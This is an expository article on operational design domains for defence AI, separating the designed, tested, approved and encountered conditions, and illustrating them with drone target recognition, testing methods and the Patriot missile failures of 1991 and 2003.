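# The operational design domain of defence AI systems and how its boundaries change

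## What is an operational design domain?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. These may include place, weather, light, speed, traffic, sensor signal quality, or anything else that affects how well the system does its task. The term comes from automated driving. Engineers in aviation and defence have since adopted it for systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that picks out vehicles in drone footage or steers an uncrewed boat. Defence adds a difficulty because the conditions a system operates in, the system itself and the permission to use it can all change after testing.

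### Origin and purpose

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include, but are not limited to, environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. This definition comes from the June 2018 edition of the standard, known as J3016. The first edition, issued in January 2014, used the phrase "driving mode", which SAE later replaced with ODD because it was imprecise, leaving out many relevant conditions.

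A feature has only one ODD, however many variables describe that ODD, and it works as designed only when every variable meets its criterion at the same time. The ODD is also independent of how much of the driving the machine does, which J3016 grades from level 0 (none) to level 5 (all of it, anywhere a human could drive). An airport people mover on an enclosed track has long counted as level 4, which means it needs no human to take over, because its surroundings are so simple. A level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build, so a buyer can learn rather little from a level without an ODD.

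ISO's *Road Vehicles* standard on ODDs, ISO 34503, contains requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions and for the format of an ODD definition that uses it. The British Standards Institution repeats the SAE wording in its vocabulary entry, *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), and refers readers to PAS 1883, a specification for ODDs.

J3016 gives the example of a driverless vehicle that operates only inside a military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 mph. These limits narrow the claim that the vehicle is safe to one that a developer can examine. Without them, the claim would extend to conditions such as fog on a mountain pass, and no programme of tests could support it. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* lists what the developer must then demonstrate: that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, that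 it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then achieves a safe state. At sunset, the claim of safe driving no longer applies, but the vehicle must still detect the failing light and reach a safe state, for example by pulling over and parking. If the developer cannot show safe driving even within the limits, York's guidance is to consider further restrictions. Here, that could mean a limit of 15 mph, which would make the claim easier to support but the vehicle less useful.

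The boundary also determines what to test. ASAM, a standards organisation whose OpenODD project concerns formats for describing ODDs, treats the scenarios a vehicle may encounter as depending on its ODD. For example, a shuttle on a fixed urban route must cope with pedestrians and cyclists, but a system for dry, divided motorways mostly does not need to.

### Four sets of conditions

Under J3016, the manufacturer determines the ODD based on what it designed the feature to do, not on measured performance. SAE states that manufacturers also assign the levels, and that nobody measures them because no complete set of tests could conclusively verify a level. A feature designed for level 5 remains level 5 even after it meets a road it cannot drive. The manufacturer's tests normally inform the assignment, but a bad result does not automatically revoke it. ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms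 related to driving automation systems*, the joint ISO and SAE edition of 2021, likewise ties the expected roles of driver and machine to the design and "not necessarily to the actual performance".

UK defence policy starts from the other end. In the directive JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the approved ODD is the environment for which there is a demonstration of acceptable performance. For anyone who has to rely on the system this is the more reassuring definition, since it costs nothing to state an intention. Still, design intent is indispensable. Engineers need a target before there is anything to test, and testers need a boundary to plan against. The trouble comes when one term has to serve for both, and it seems better to separate four sets:

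- D, the designed domain: the conditions for which the makers built the system. This is the ODD in SAE's sense.
- T, the demonstrated domain: the conditions in which tests have shown acceptable performance.
- A, the approved domain: the conditions in which the responsible authority permits use.
- E(t), the encountered conditions: those that the system actually meets at time t.

An excursion is a period in which E(t) lies outside A. Approval without evidence is a different fault, in which some part of A lies outside T. It can exist before the system starts operating.

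The vehicle on the military base illustrates both, with invented test results. Testers have driven it in dry daylight at up to 25 mph, but in rain only at up to 15 mph. The base commander has approved daylight use at up to 25 mph in all weathers. One afternoon the vehicle is doing 22 mph in a downpour. It is inside A, so there is no excursion, and software that compared the conditions with the approval would raise no alarm. But it is outside T, and nobody knows how well it brakes in those conditions. If the testers had also run the vehicle at night with good results, but the approval still covered only daylight, a night drive would be an excursion even though the evidence for it was sound. T would then extend beyond D as well, and the commander could resolve the problem with a decision, perhaps without any new engineering.

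The UK wording excludes the downpour because it defines what the authority approves as what someone has demonstrated. In practice, an authority in a hurry could still approve more than anyone has demonstrated, which is why A and T need to be kept separate.

T is also the hardest of the four to draw, because each test covers only one point in a region. Ten conditions with five settings each give 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations. No programme will try them all, so evaluators have to infer how the system behaves between the tested points.

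### Acceptable at what?

So far the sets contain only conditions. Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, give a formal definition that adds what the system delivers. They write on self-adaptive software, which changes its own configuration as circumstances change. Let C be the contexts in which the system should operate, U the possible levels of utility (how useful the system is in meeting its requirements), R the requirements and B the constraints on the design. The ODD of a system S is then a set of pairs:

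ODD(S) = {(u, c) : c ∈ C, u ∈ U, and (u, c) satisfies R, B and C}

The worked example is a network of battery-powered sensors that send readings by radio to a central gateway. The context is radio interference, on a scale from 0 dB (mildest) to −30 dB (worst), and the utility is throughput. The network can deliver 30 packets per second while interference stays between 0 and −10 dB, and 10 packets per second when it is as bad as −30 dB. Interference of −30 dB is therefore inside the ODD for a user who needs 10 packets per second but outside it for one who needs 30. Once the required utility is fixed, the pairs reduce to a set of contexts. D, T and A are each sets of this kind, so they all depend on the required utility, and raising it shrinks them even if the surroundings have not changed.

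The network's configuration also matters. To deliver 5 packets per second at −28 dB, the sensors must transmit at maximum power, and the network lasts one to three years. At −5 dB, minimum power is enough for the same throughput, and the network lasts five to eight years. Switching between these settings moves the network within its ODD. To reach 40 packets per second at −20 dB, the network might need a new mechanism, such as a choice of radio settings. Weyns and Andersson count that as evolution of the system, and the new ODD is the union of the old one and the added region.

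They also hold that every piece of software has an ODD, even if no one has written it down, and that the ODD of a system with learning elements may be hard to determine precisely in advance. An ODD can also include conditions that are not physical. Romanova (2024), in *Elements of Legislation for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes an ODD for software that manages companies, where laws and regulations make up a large part of the operating context.

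### The aircraft and the component

In civil aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses two terms where the road standards use one. Its concept paper on machine learning uses operational domain (OD) for the whole AI-based system and ODD for the AI component inside it. The OD covers the conditions that aviation engineers have always recorded, such as geography and weather, though EASA wants them recorded more formally. The ODD refines the OD to the level of detail that model designers need, and it guides how they select, collect and prepare data and how they monitor data in operation.

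A hypothetical camera system that finds the runway during an approach might have an OD that lists airports, visibility and altitude. The ODD of its image-recognition component would add picture brightness, runway width in pixels and the amount of blur. On a clear day with dirt smeared on the lens, the flight would be well inside the OD while the component received pictures from outside its ODD, which a system-level description alone would not show.

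Writing either description is hard. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper with authors at the German Aerospace Center, proposes a tabular language for both domains on the grounds that developers have no further guidance on defining them. Part of the difficulty is that conditions interact. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) distinguish the taxonomy of an ODD, its list of parameters and their ranges, from its ontology, the way those parameters depend on one another. An aircraft's landing speed, for example, depends on weather and visibility. Experts can often state the ranges, but Christensen and colleagues judge that the dependencies are sometimes almost impossible to define beforehand, so a declared ODD is an approximation and often incomplete.

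### Why a trained model depends on its data

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) contrasts conventional software, where a programmer specifies the intended behaviour, with machine learning, where a statistical algorithm infers it from data. Developers usually collect examples that pair an input with its correct answer, such as a photograph with the label "truck". The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its answers on these examples are mostly right. The developers then test the model on examples that they held back. A good score shows that the model can handle new cases of the same sort, but it is weak evidence about other sorts of cases, because nothing in the procedure constrained the model's answers to them.

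Statisticians describe "the same sort" with a joint distribution p(x, y), which shows how often each input x occurs with each correct answer y. Distribution shift occurs when this distribution differs between the training or test data and the data in use. It takes three basic forms, which may occur together.

The distribution of inputs, p(x), may change while the correct answer for any given input stays the same, so that p(y | x) is constant. This is usually called covariate shift. For example, a model trained on photographs of trucks in summer may be given photographs of trucks under snow, which were rare or absent in its training data.

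The frequencies of the classes may change, which is known as label shift or prior shift. A detector might flag 90 per cent of tanks and, wrongly, 5 per cent of everything else. In a test set of 1,000 pictures, half of them showing tanks, it raises 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so about 95 per cent of its alarms are right. In the field, only 10 pictures in 1,000 show a tank. With the same error rates, the detector now raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15 per cent are right. Developers may create such a gap on purpose. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that rare classes might need to be over-represented in the data for the model to classify them properly.

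The relation between inputs and correct answers, p(y | x), may also change, which is called concept shift. For example, an armed group might start using a make of pickup that only farmers drove before. The pictures look the same, but the correct label has changed. This is the hardest kind of shift to notice because the inputs alone may show no sign of it.

Distribution shift can occur without leaving a domain. A domain records which conditions are admissible, but a model's average score also depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose A includes rain, and a model errs on 2 per cent of dry-weather pictures and 10 per cent of rainy ones. Its error rate is 2.4 per cent where it rains 5 per cent of the time and 6.8 per cent where it rains 60 per cent of the time.

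The method that Christensen and colleagues propose for building an ODD out of collected data makes the difference visible. They surround each recorded condition xᵢ with a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance, and combine these into one score:

α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

A condition x is inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold, which they calibrate on held-back records. If some records are known to lie outside the ODD, they narrow the nearby bells until each of those records scores safely below the threshold. They merge duplicate records before these steps, so how often a condition occurred does not affect the shape of the region. The resulting region shows where data exist, but closeness to a recorded condition does not by itself establish that the system performed well there.

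### The assurance case

Engineers need an argument to get from test results to a statement about a whole domain, and they set it out in an assurance case, called a safety case when the main claim concerns safety. The claims state what is supposed to be true of the system, usually with one main claim divided into smaller ones. The evidence consists of test results, analyses, records of the data and experience in use. The argument explains why this evidence, if sound, supports the claims. To be complete, the main claim must specify the domain, meaning the conditions in which the claim holds.

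The main claim for the vehicle on the base might be that it does not injure pedestrians in daylight at up to 25 mph within the fence. One smaller claim is that it detects a person at 40 metres, and the evidence is 2,000 trials on a test track. The argument has to show that these results apply to the base because the surfaces are similar, the cameras are of the same type, and the people in the trials wore what people on the base wear. Critics of an assurance case tend to do best by attacking such connections, because the trials themselves may be sound. The connections also rest on assumptions that someone has to write down. If the base issues new camouflage clothing, the 2,000 results remain valid, but one of the assumptions linking them to the claim no longer holds.

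## What must the domain of a military system describe?

The domain of a military system must describe every condition that could affect how well the system does its task. Many of these conditions, such as weather, light and terrain, also apply to road vehicles. Defence adds conditions that an opponent chooses, such as camouflage and jamming, and the list gets long even for a simple system. An example of a simple system is a hypothetical drone that films the ground while onboard software picks out military vehicles and reports each one's type and position to an operator.

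### The attributes

Terrain and season determine the background against which the software has to find a vehicle. In TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*, Andreas Hellander, chief executive of the Swedish drone-software company Scaleout, says that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city. A value such as "Arctic" is too broad, because it covers several conditions that affect different parts of a drone. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Advancing NATO Readiness in the Arctic* (2025) lists harsh temperatures, deep snow, limited daylight and magnetic interference. Cold drains the battery, snow changes the picture, and magnetic interference disturbs the compass. In flight, the drone can measure temperature and look up the terrain on a stored map. Snow cover and fog are harder to assess, because a small drone may have only its own pictures to go by.

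The sensor and its viewing geometry determine how much detail of a vehicle the software receives. With a camera 4,000 pixels wide and a 40° field of view, a 6-metre truck spans about 33 pixels at 1 km and about 16 at 2 km. A view from directly above also shows the roof but hides the wheels. The drone can calculate range and angle from its height and the direction of the camera, so it can check this attribute fairly easily.

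The description of targets has to include the types of vehicle, their versions, and whether crews have painted them, covered them with nets or set out decoys. This affects more than recognition. The drone software in Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) estimates distance from the apparent size of a vehicle and the known size of its type:

distance ≈ focal length × true size / size in the image

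If the software mistakes a 6-metre vehicle 600 m away for a 7-metre type, it calculates the distance as 700 m. The drone has no separate instrument that would reveal the mistake. Decoys pose the same problem, because only the camera could expose them and they are designed to fool it.

Civilian vehicles may resemble military ones, which raises the number of false alarms, and a false alarm can do more harm where civilians are present. Friendly vehicles can also be mistaken for enemy ones. Russia and Ukraine both field T-72 tanks, so an operator with a perfect classifier of vehicle types still wouldn't know whose tank it is. Friendly units can broadcast their positions while the radio links work, but identifying civilians depends on the drone's camera or on what planners knew before take-off.

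The domain needs at least two entries for jamming, one for the link to the operator and one for satellite navigation. Fortune (2025) describes Russian jamming in Ukraine that makes drones veer off course or crash. The V-BAT, a surveillance drone from the US company Shield AI, passed Ukrainian jamming tests after eight months of changes in 2024. A receiver can directly detect a lost link or a missing satellite signal. Spoofing, in which the opponent transmits false navigation signals, is harder to notice because the receiver may still show a good position fix.

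Mission length is easy to measure and is a proxy for several other changes. As a mission goes on, the light fades, the battery runs down, and position errors accumulate if there is no satellite fix. The weather is also more likely to change during a five-hour flight than a five-minute one.

The description should include the operator because the same output can help one person and mislead another. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe a hypothetical assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If its recommendations take too long to understand, controllers may start to ignore them or accept them without understanding them. A drone classifier approved for an analyst with thirty seconds per alert may therefore be unsuitable for one with three. Operators' training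 records can be checked before a mission. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators during the mission for unusual patterns of acceptance, which is an indirect but practical measure.

### Older military equivalents

Armed forces described the limits of their equipment long before they used machine learning. The flight envelope of an aircraft is the set of combinations of speed, altitude and load factor (lift as a multiple of weight) in which it can fly safely. These limits depend on one another, so separate ranges for speed and load factor would include combinations that the aircraft cannot fly. The maximum load factor a wing can produce before stalling grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft that stalls at 100 knots in level flight can reach a load factor of at most 2.25 at 150 knots and 4 at 200 knots. At higher speeds, structural strength sets the limit.

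Test pilots fly a limited number of points in an aircraft's flight envelope, and engineers use aerodynamics and structural theory to predict how the aircraft will behave between them. No comparable theory lets engineers predict a trained classifier's results in fog from its results in rain.

In the UK, a document called the Release to Service authorises crews to fly a type of military aircraft and sets the limits for doing so. It corresponds to the approved domain and can be narrower than the envelope. A separate document, the statement of operating intent and usage, describes how crews will use the fleet and how they have used it, including the types of sortie and how often they fly each one. Engineers compare this with the assumptions behind the aircraft's fatigue life. A fleet can stay inside its envelope on every flight and still wear out early if crews fly more low-level sorties than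 the designers assumed. A classifier's average error rate also depends on how often each condition occurs, so a list of admissible conditions would not reveal the equivalent problem.

The closest precursor to a military ODD comes from automatic target recognition, which develops software to find and identify targets in sensor data. Researchers in this field group operating conditions under the sensor, the target and the environment. They still use radar images of military vehicles collected in the 1990s by a US programme called MSTAR. They commonly distinguish standard operating conditions, where the test images resemble the training images, from extended ones, where something has changed. For instance, a model trained on images from a radar looking down at 17° might be tested on images taken at 15° in the standard case and at 30° in the extended case. Other extended conditions include a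 different version of a tank or an added fuel drum. Recognition scores usually fall under extended conditions. The three groups leave out the operator and the radio links, which a drone in service also needs.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose the developers of the vehicle-spotting drone settle on eight attributes:

| Attribute | Values | Can the drone check it in flight? |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | open, wooded, urban, mountainous | Yes, from a map and its position |
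| Ground cover | green, bare, snow | Partly, from the date and its pictures |
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, snowfall | Partly, from picture contrast |
| Light | day, twilight, night | Yes |
| Viewing angle | steep, oblique, shallow | Yes |
| Target state | plain, camouflage paint, netting, decoys nearby | Not independently of the classifier's camera |
| Civilian traffic | none, light, heavy | Only with the same camera |
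| Links and navigation | both working, link lost, both lost | Mostly, though spoofing may go unnoticed |

The table gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 15,552 combinations. Testing each one once, at ten flights a day, would take more than four years. The table leaves out mission length and operator training. If the developers hold these fixed, their results apply only to flights of that length by operators with that training. Including three values for each would raise the total to 139,968 combinations.

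Software testers often reduce such numbers with pairwise coverage, which requires each pair of values from two different attributes to appear in at least one test. Terrain and weather have 16 pairs of values, and each test covers only one of them, so the drone needs at least 16 tests. It may need a few more, because the same tests must also cover the other 302 pairs. This cuts thousands of flights to a few days' work and reliably triggers any fault that two values are enough to cause.

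A pairwise test set can miss faults that occur only when three conditions combine. Suppose the drone's classifier finds netted vehicles in woods on a clear day and netted vehicles in fog on open ground, but overlooks netted vehicles in foggy woods. A pairwise set must include woods with fog, woods with netting, and fog with netting, but these pairs may occur in three separate tests, and the drone may pass them all. Terrain, weather and target state have 64 combinations, and 16 tests can cover at most 16 of them. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 64 tests.

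Pairwise coverage also provides little evidence about how often the classifier fails. Even if the 16 tests were a random sample of real use, passing all of them would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is at most 17 per cent. In fact, the testers chose them to cover pairs, so fog would appear in about a quarter of them even if the drone were going to a region where fog is rare.

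### Domains with probabilities

In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) includes the proportions of different inputs in the domain's description. In his example, two testers measure the same classifier's accuracy at 94 and 86 per cent because one uses mostly pictures of cats and the other mostly pictures of dogs. Both could have reached the figure for Germany, 90.7 per cent, by weighting their results by the country's ratio of dogs to cats.

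His proposal, a "probabilistically extended ontology", divides the domain into classes of situation and assigns each class a probability of occurring. The main example is a train that must detect obstacles. The model describes a track as a list of parts, each with a class of length, a class of curvature and a direction. It describes a signal by its type, its state and its position (how far along the track, how far to the side and how high). Each combination of classes is an abstract test case, which the tester makes concrete by picking actual lengths and curvatures at random from within the classes.

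The modeller states how often each value occurs overall and adds rules for the dependencies, such as that summer is usually warmer than winter, because writing down a probability for every combination would be unmanageable. An algorithm then completes the joint distribution, from which the testers draw their cases. Modellers should keep dividing classes until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each one, though Wiesbrock concedes that doing this systematically is hardly possible with realistic resources. He reports that in his earlier experiments even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial selection.

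If each test either passes or fails, and testers draw cases in proportion to how often they occur in real use, the number of tests needed does not depend on the number of combinations. Testers need 299 tests without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. They need the same number for the drone's 15,552 combinations as for a million.

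This condition is the weak point in defence, because the opponent influences the proportions. A model that gives fog a probability of 5 per cent is a poor guide if enemy units learn to move in fog. The drone's average result could be excellent even if it is useless on the foggy days when the enemy moves. It seems wise to report results for each class as well as the average. Wiesbrock's methods include re-evaluating existing test results, so planners who expected more fog could reweight those results without flying again, as long as the tests had covered fog well enough.

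### Domains from records

Another approach starts from recorded conditions rather than a list of attributes. Christensen and colleagues surround each recorded condition with a bell-shaped function. They tested this method on preliminary versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose correct domain was already known, so they could check the result. They built one region from 622,110 recorded states for the component that avoids collisions by climbing or descending, and another from 385,925 states for the component that turns the aircraft.

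More than 99 per cent of the validation points that the method accepted lay in the correct domain, but the method missed much of that domain. At a threshold meant to reject no more than 10 per cent of conditions like those in the records, it accepted only 59 per cent of the validation points in the vertical component's domain and 46 per cent of those in the horizontal component's, because the records did not cover large parts of either domain. A military drone with records only from peacetime exercises would have the same problem. The derived region would exclude much of what the drone meets in a war, which may well be an accurate reflection of the evidence, but planners could do little with it.

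The method handles gaps in a domain well, which matters wherever safe conditions lie on both sides of a dangerous one. When Christensen and colleagues cut a region out of the vertical component's domain, a convex hull (the smallest shape without dents that contains all the records) wrongly accepted 55 per cent of test points in the gap. Their method accepted 4.2 per cent, and 0.55 per cent after they gave it examples from the gap to exclude.

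Results were less stable when data were sparse. In an artificial test with five parameters and a fixed threshold, the derived and true regions overlapped by at most 3 per cent with the default width of the bells and by up to 59 per cent with another width. The method describes conditions by continuous parameters, but several of the drone's eight attributes are categories, such as netting and camouflage paint, with no obvious distance between them.

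Christensen and colleagues have not tested the method with mislabelled records or with a shift between development and operation. Such a shift is likely in war, so the method seems more useful for checking a domain that experts have written than for replacing it.

### Can anyone specify a battlefield?

This approach may not suit a contested battlefield, because an opponent will look for whatever the description leaves out. Road users vary a great deal, but they rarely try to make a vehicle's software fail. In *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence*, Pearson, Jolley and Evans (2018) list deception by an active opponent, possibly managed by AI, among the open research questions for military AI. They add that forces often operate in new settings with very little training data, in a congested and contested radio spectrum, and alongside coalition partners with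 different policies. Larwood and colleagues say that how to validate any ODD is an open research question, and that a system may have difficulty detecting that it has reached the edge of its ODD.

The objection is strong against any claim that a list of conditions is complete, and against any fixed set of frequencies. It is weaker against the domain itself, because a domain limits a claim about performance and does not have to predict what the enemy will do. Developers can also describe many conditions by their effect on the system, whatever the cause. For example, they might require at least 25 pixels across a vehicle, a minimum contrast in the picture, and no more than three minutes without a position fix. Whether the opponent uses a new jammer or an old one makes little difference to the last limit.

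Decoys and new camouflage patterns can cause the system to give a wrong answer even when the picture is sharp. The domain can list only the kinds that testers have tried, and the force must rely on intelligence reports to learn of others. It therefore makes sense to define the domain as much as possible by conditions that people control, such as the place, time and length of a mission.

### A limit for one mission

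A Swedish demonstration in January 2026 relied on limits of this kind. The Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme of BAE Systems Bofors is developing a low-cost drone that searches for a target and attacks it, using on-board AI from Scaleout. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that the drone flew over a snow-covered test range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. Nobody chose the target during the flight, but people had set the mission's parameters beforehand, and the headline mentions a "human-drawn map". Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320.

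There is little evidence for the map. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* describes how the drone selected targets according to mission requirements but mentions no geographic boundary, and TechRadar notes that BAE's own release on the event omits the strike. There is better evidence of the geographic limits around a separate Scaleout test at the Bofors range in Karlskoga. Bofors Test Center's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* describes 1,000 cubic kilometres of airspace, a general authorisation from the Swedish authorities to test uncrewed systems, and a service that arranges the permits for each customer's missions.

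A map drawn for one flight is an approved domain that lasts for minutes, so it is much easier to justify than a standing approval. The planners can check the weather that morning, locate friendly troops and leave a village off the map. For the vehicle-spotting drone, a short flight over a small area might fix terrain, ground cover, weather and light at one value each. That would cut the 15,552 combinations to 108, and using a range closed to civilians would cut them further, to 36.

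Defining a boundary does not show that the classifier works inside it. The ALMA drone had a continuous connection and a pilot on standby, so its success is only weak evidence of how it would fly after losing the link. Scaleout reports that heavy fog made detection difficult for its models in a separate test at −18 °C over snow, but it gives no error rates.

A geographic limit also depends on how accurately the drone can determine its position. Suppose jamming removes satellite navigation and the drone's position error grows by 2 per cent of the distance flown. After 5 km, the drone could be 100 m from where its software places it. If the permitted area borders a village, planners would have to set the boundary at least 100 m short of the first house.

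## Why do the boundaries move in defence?

The boundaries move for five main reasons, which affect different sets of conditions and call for different responses. For example, new tests can replace outdated evidence, but they cannot restore a permission that a government has withdrawn.

### Five causes

The table shows how each cause affects the designed domain D, the demonstrated domain T, the approved domain A and the encountered conditions E(t).

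| Cause | D | T | A | E(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New theatre or season | Same | Same | Same | Move |
| An adversary who adapts | Same | May shrink | Same | Move, often towards the system's weaknesses |
| New task or way of use | Shrinks if the task demands more | Shrinks if the task demands more | Shrinks if the task demands more | May move |
| Change in the system | Changes if engineers intend it | Changes, often by an unknown amount | Same until the authority acts | Same |
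| Change in permission | Same | Same | Grows or shrinks | May follow A |

Planners can usually anticipate a new theatre or season because they know the date and the destination, but they cannot list everything they will find there, especially on land. *Overcoming Challenges for Strategic Advantage*, an article on AI in the Australian Army, describes the number of possible terrain and human variables on land as unbounded.

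An adversary can shrink T as well as move E(t). Suppose tests have shown that the vehicle-spotting drone finds tanks under netting, and the adversary then issues a new kind of net. The written condition is still "netting", but the old results no longer support it because they don't cover the new net.

A new task changes what counts as acceptable performance. An 80 m error in a vehicle's position hardly matters when analysts use the drone's reports to count vehicles, but it could put a shell into a house if artillery crews start firing at the reported positions. Using the drone differently, such as on longer flights, can also move E(t).

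Some changes in the system are accidental, such as a scratched lens, which reduces T. A new processor may take longer to finish its calculations than the old one did. Retraining replaces the model's internal numbers, so all earlier test results are from a model that is no longer in use, and T is uncertain until testers repeat their tests.

Permission can change overnight even when nothing else does. Rules of engagement are a force's orders on when and against what it may use its weapons. If new rules or new legal advice forbid strikes near a hospital based on the drone's reports, A shrinks, even though the drone still finds vehicles there as well as it did before. In a coalition, the domain of a joint mission is the overlap between what the partners permit. If one partner allows use only in open country and another only by day, the mission is limited to open country by day. There is little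 research on this cause. *Overcoming Challenges for Strategic Advantage* leaves law, policy and the priorities of Australia's partners in the AUKUS pact, the UK and the US, to future work.

A company can have an effect similar to a government's. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, lists geofencing among the risks of Ukraine's reliance on commercial satellites. With geofencing, the provider limits where its service works. This resembles a withdrawn permission, but it belongs in E(t) because a drone would register it as a lost link.

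### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air-defence battery there had failed to track it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a US General Accounting Office report to Congress, traces the failure to how the software calculated time. Patriot was automated but was not a learning system. Programmers had written every rule it followed, so the failure can be reconstructed almost exactly.

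The designers had expected Patriot to operate in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, or 1,500 mph. They also expected crews to run it for only a few hours at each site and to move it often to avoid detection. In the Gulf, crews mostly kept it in fixed positions to defend against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5, or 3,750 mph. By 25 February the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

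After Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the target's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The system then processed only the radar returns from a small region around that point, called the range gate, so it could not detect a missile outside the gate.

The clock counted time in tenths of a second, and the software converted the count into seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has an endless expansion, as one third does in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), worked out that the software used 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰) instead. Each tick of the clock therefore lost 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ seconds, or about 0.000000095 seconds. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times:

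3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO gives the resulting errors in tracking:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Approximate shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At 3,750 mph (about 1,680 metres per second), the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 m. This difference hardly matters, because the system would already have lost track of a Scud after about 20 hours.

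Skeel points out that a slow clock would not have caused this failure by itself. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the software makes the same proportional error in both times, the errors almost cancel. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels 2 mm. According to Skeel, the errors stopped cancelling because programmers had modified the software to cope with fast ballistic missiles. They added a more accurate time conversion, but not in all of the half-dozen or so places that needed it, so the software subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one. GAO does not mention this partial change, and Skeel does not name his source for it. If he is right, the failure resulted from a combination of a new target, a new way of using the system and a change to the system itself.

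Even with the mixed software, Patriot's error would have been nearly harmless in the use its designers had in mind. Against an aircraft flying at 1,500 mph, after the system had run for four hours, the error would have been about 9 m. A Scud moves about three times as fast, and the battery had been running 25 times as long, so the error was about 75 times larger.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data that showed the range gate shifting by 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run the system for that long, and they did not use the data to work out when it would fail. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but they gave no number of hours, so crews did not know how long they could safely run the system. The corrected software reached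 Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so an instruction to restart every eight hours would have kept the error to about 55 m. The Army also knew little about how its batteries were running. US commanders did not attach external data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, although Israeli commanders used them. Even a correct range gate might not have saved the barracks, as Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriot missiles could hit Scuds at all.

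### Iraq, 2003

*Patriot System Performance*, a report by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviews how Patriot units performed in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of these engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. But Patriot units also fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members.

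The board found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This arrangement suits a heavy missile attack, which leaves little time for human judgement. In Iraq, however, there were only nine missile engagements in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Neither missiles nor aircraft were new to the system, but the ratio between them was very different from the one it was set up for.

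This is a form of label shift, and it means that even a very low error rate matters. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If a unit mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million observations, two million observations would produce two mistakes. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in the war, which matches two out of eleven. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles in the same month, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2 per cent of engagements. The percentage depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires, so the percentage alone would be a poor measure of the software.

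Proportions were only part of the problem. The radio system meant to identify friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and Patriot batteries received little information from other air-defence systems. The board noted that the data were often insufficient to establish the exact causes.

An approval that depends on the type of target is only as reliable as the system's classification of that target. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. It was allowed to engage ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In one incident the system classified a friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and in the other it classified another as a ballistic missile, so both engagements appeared to be permitted.

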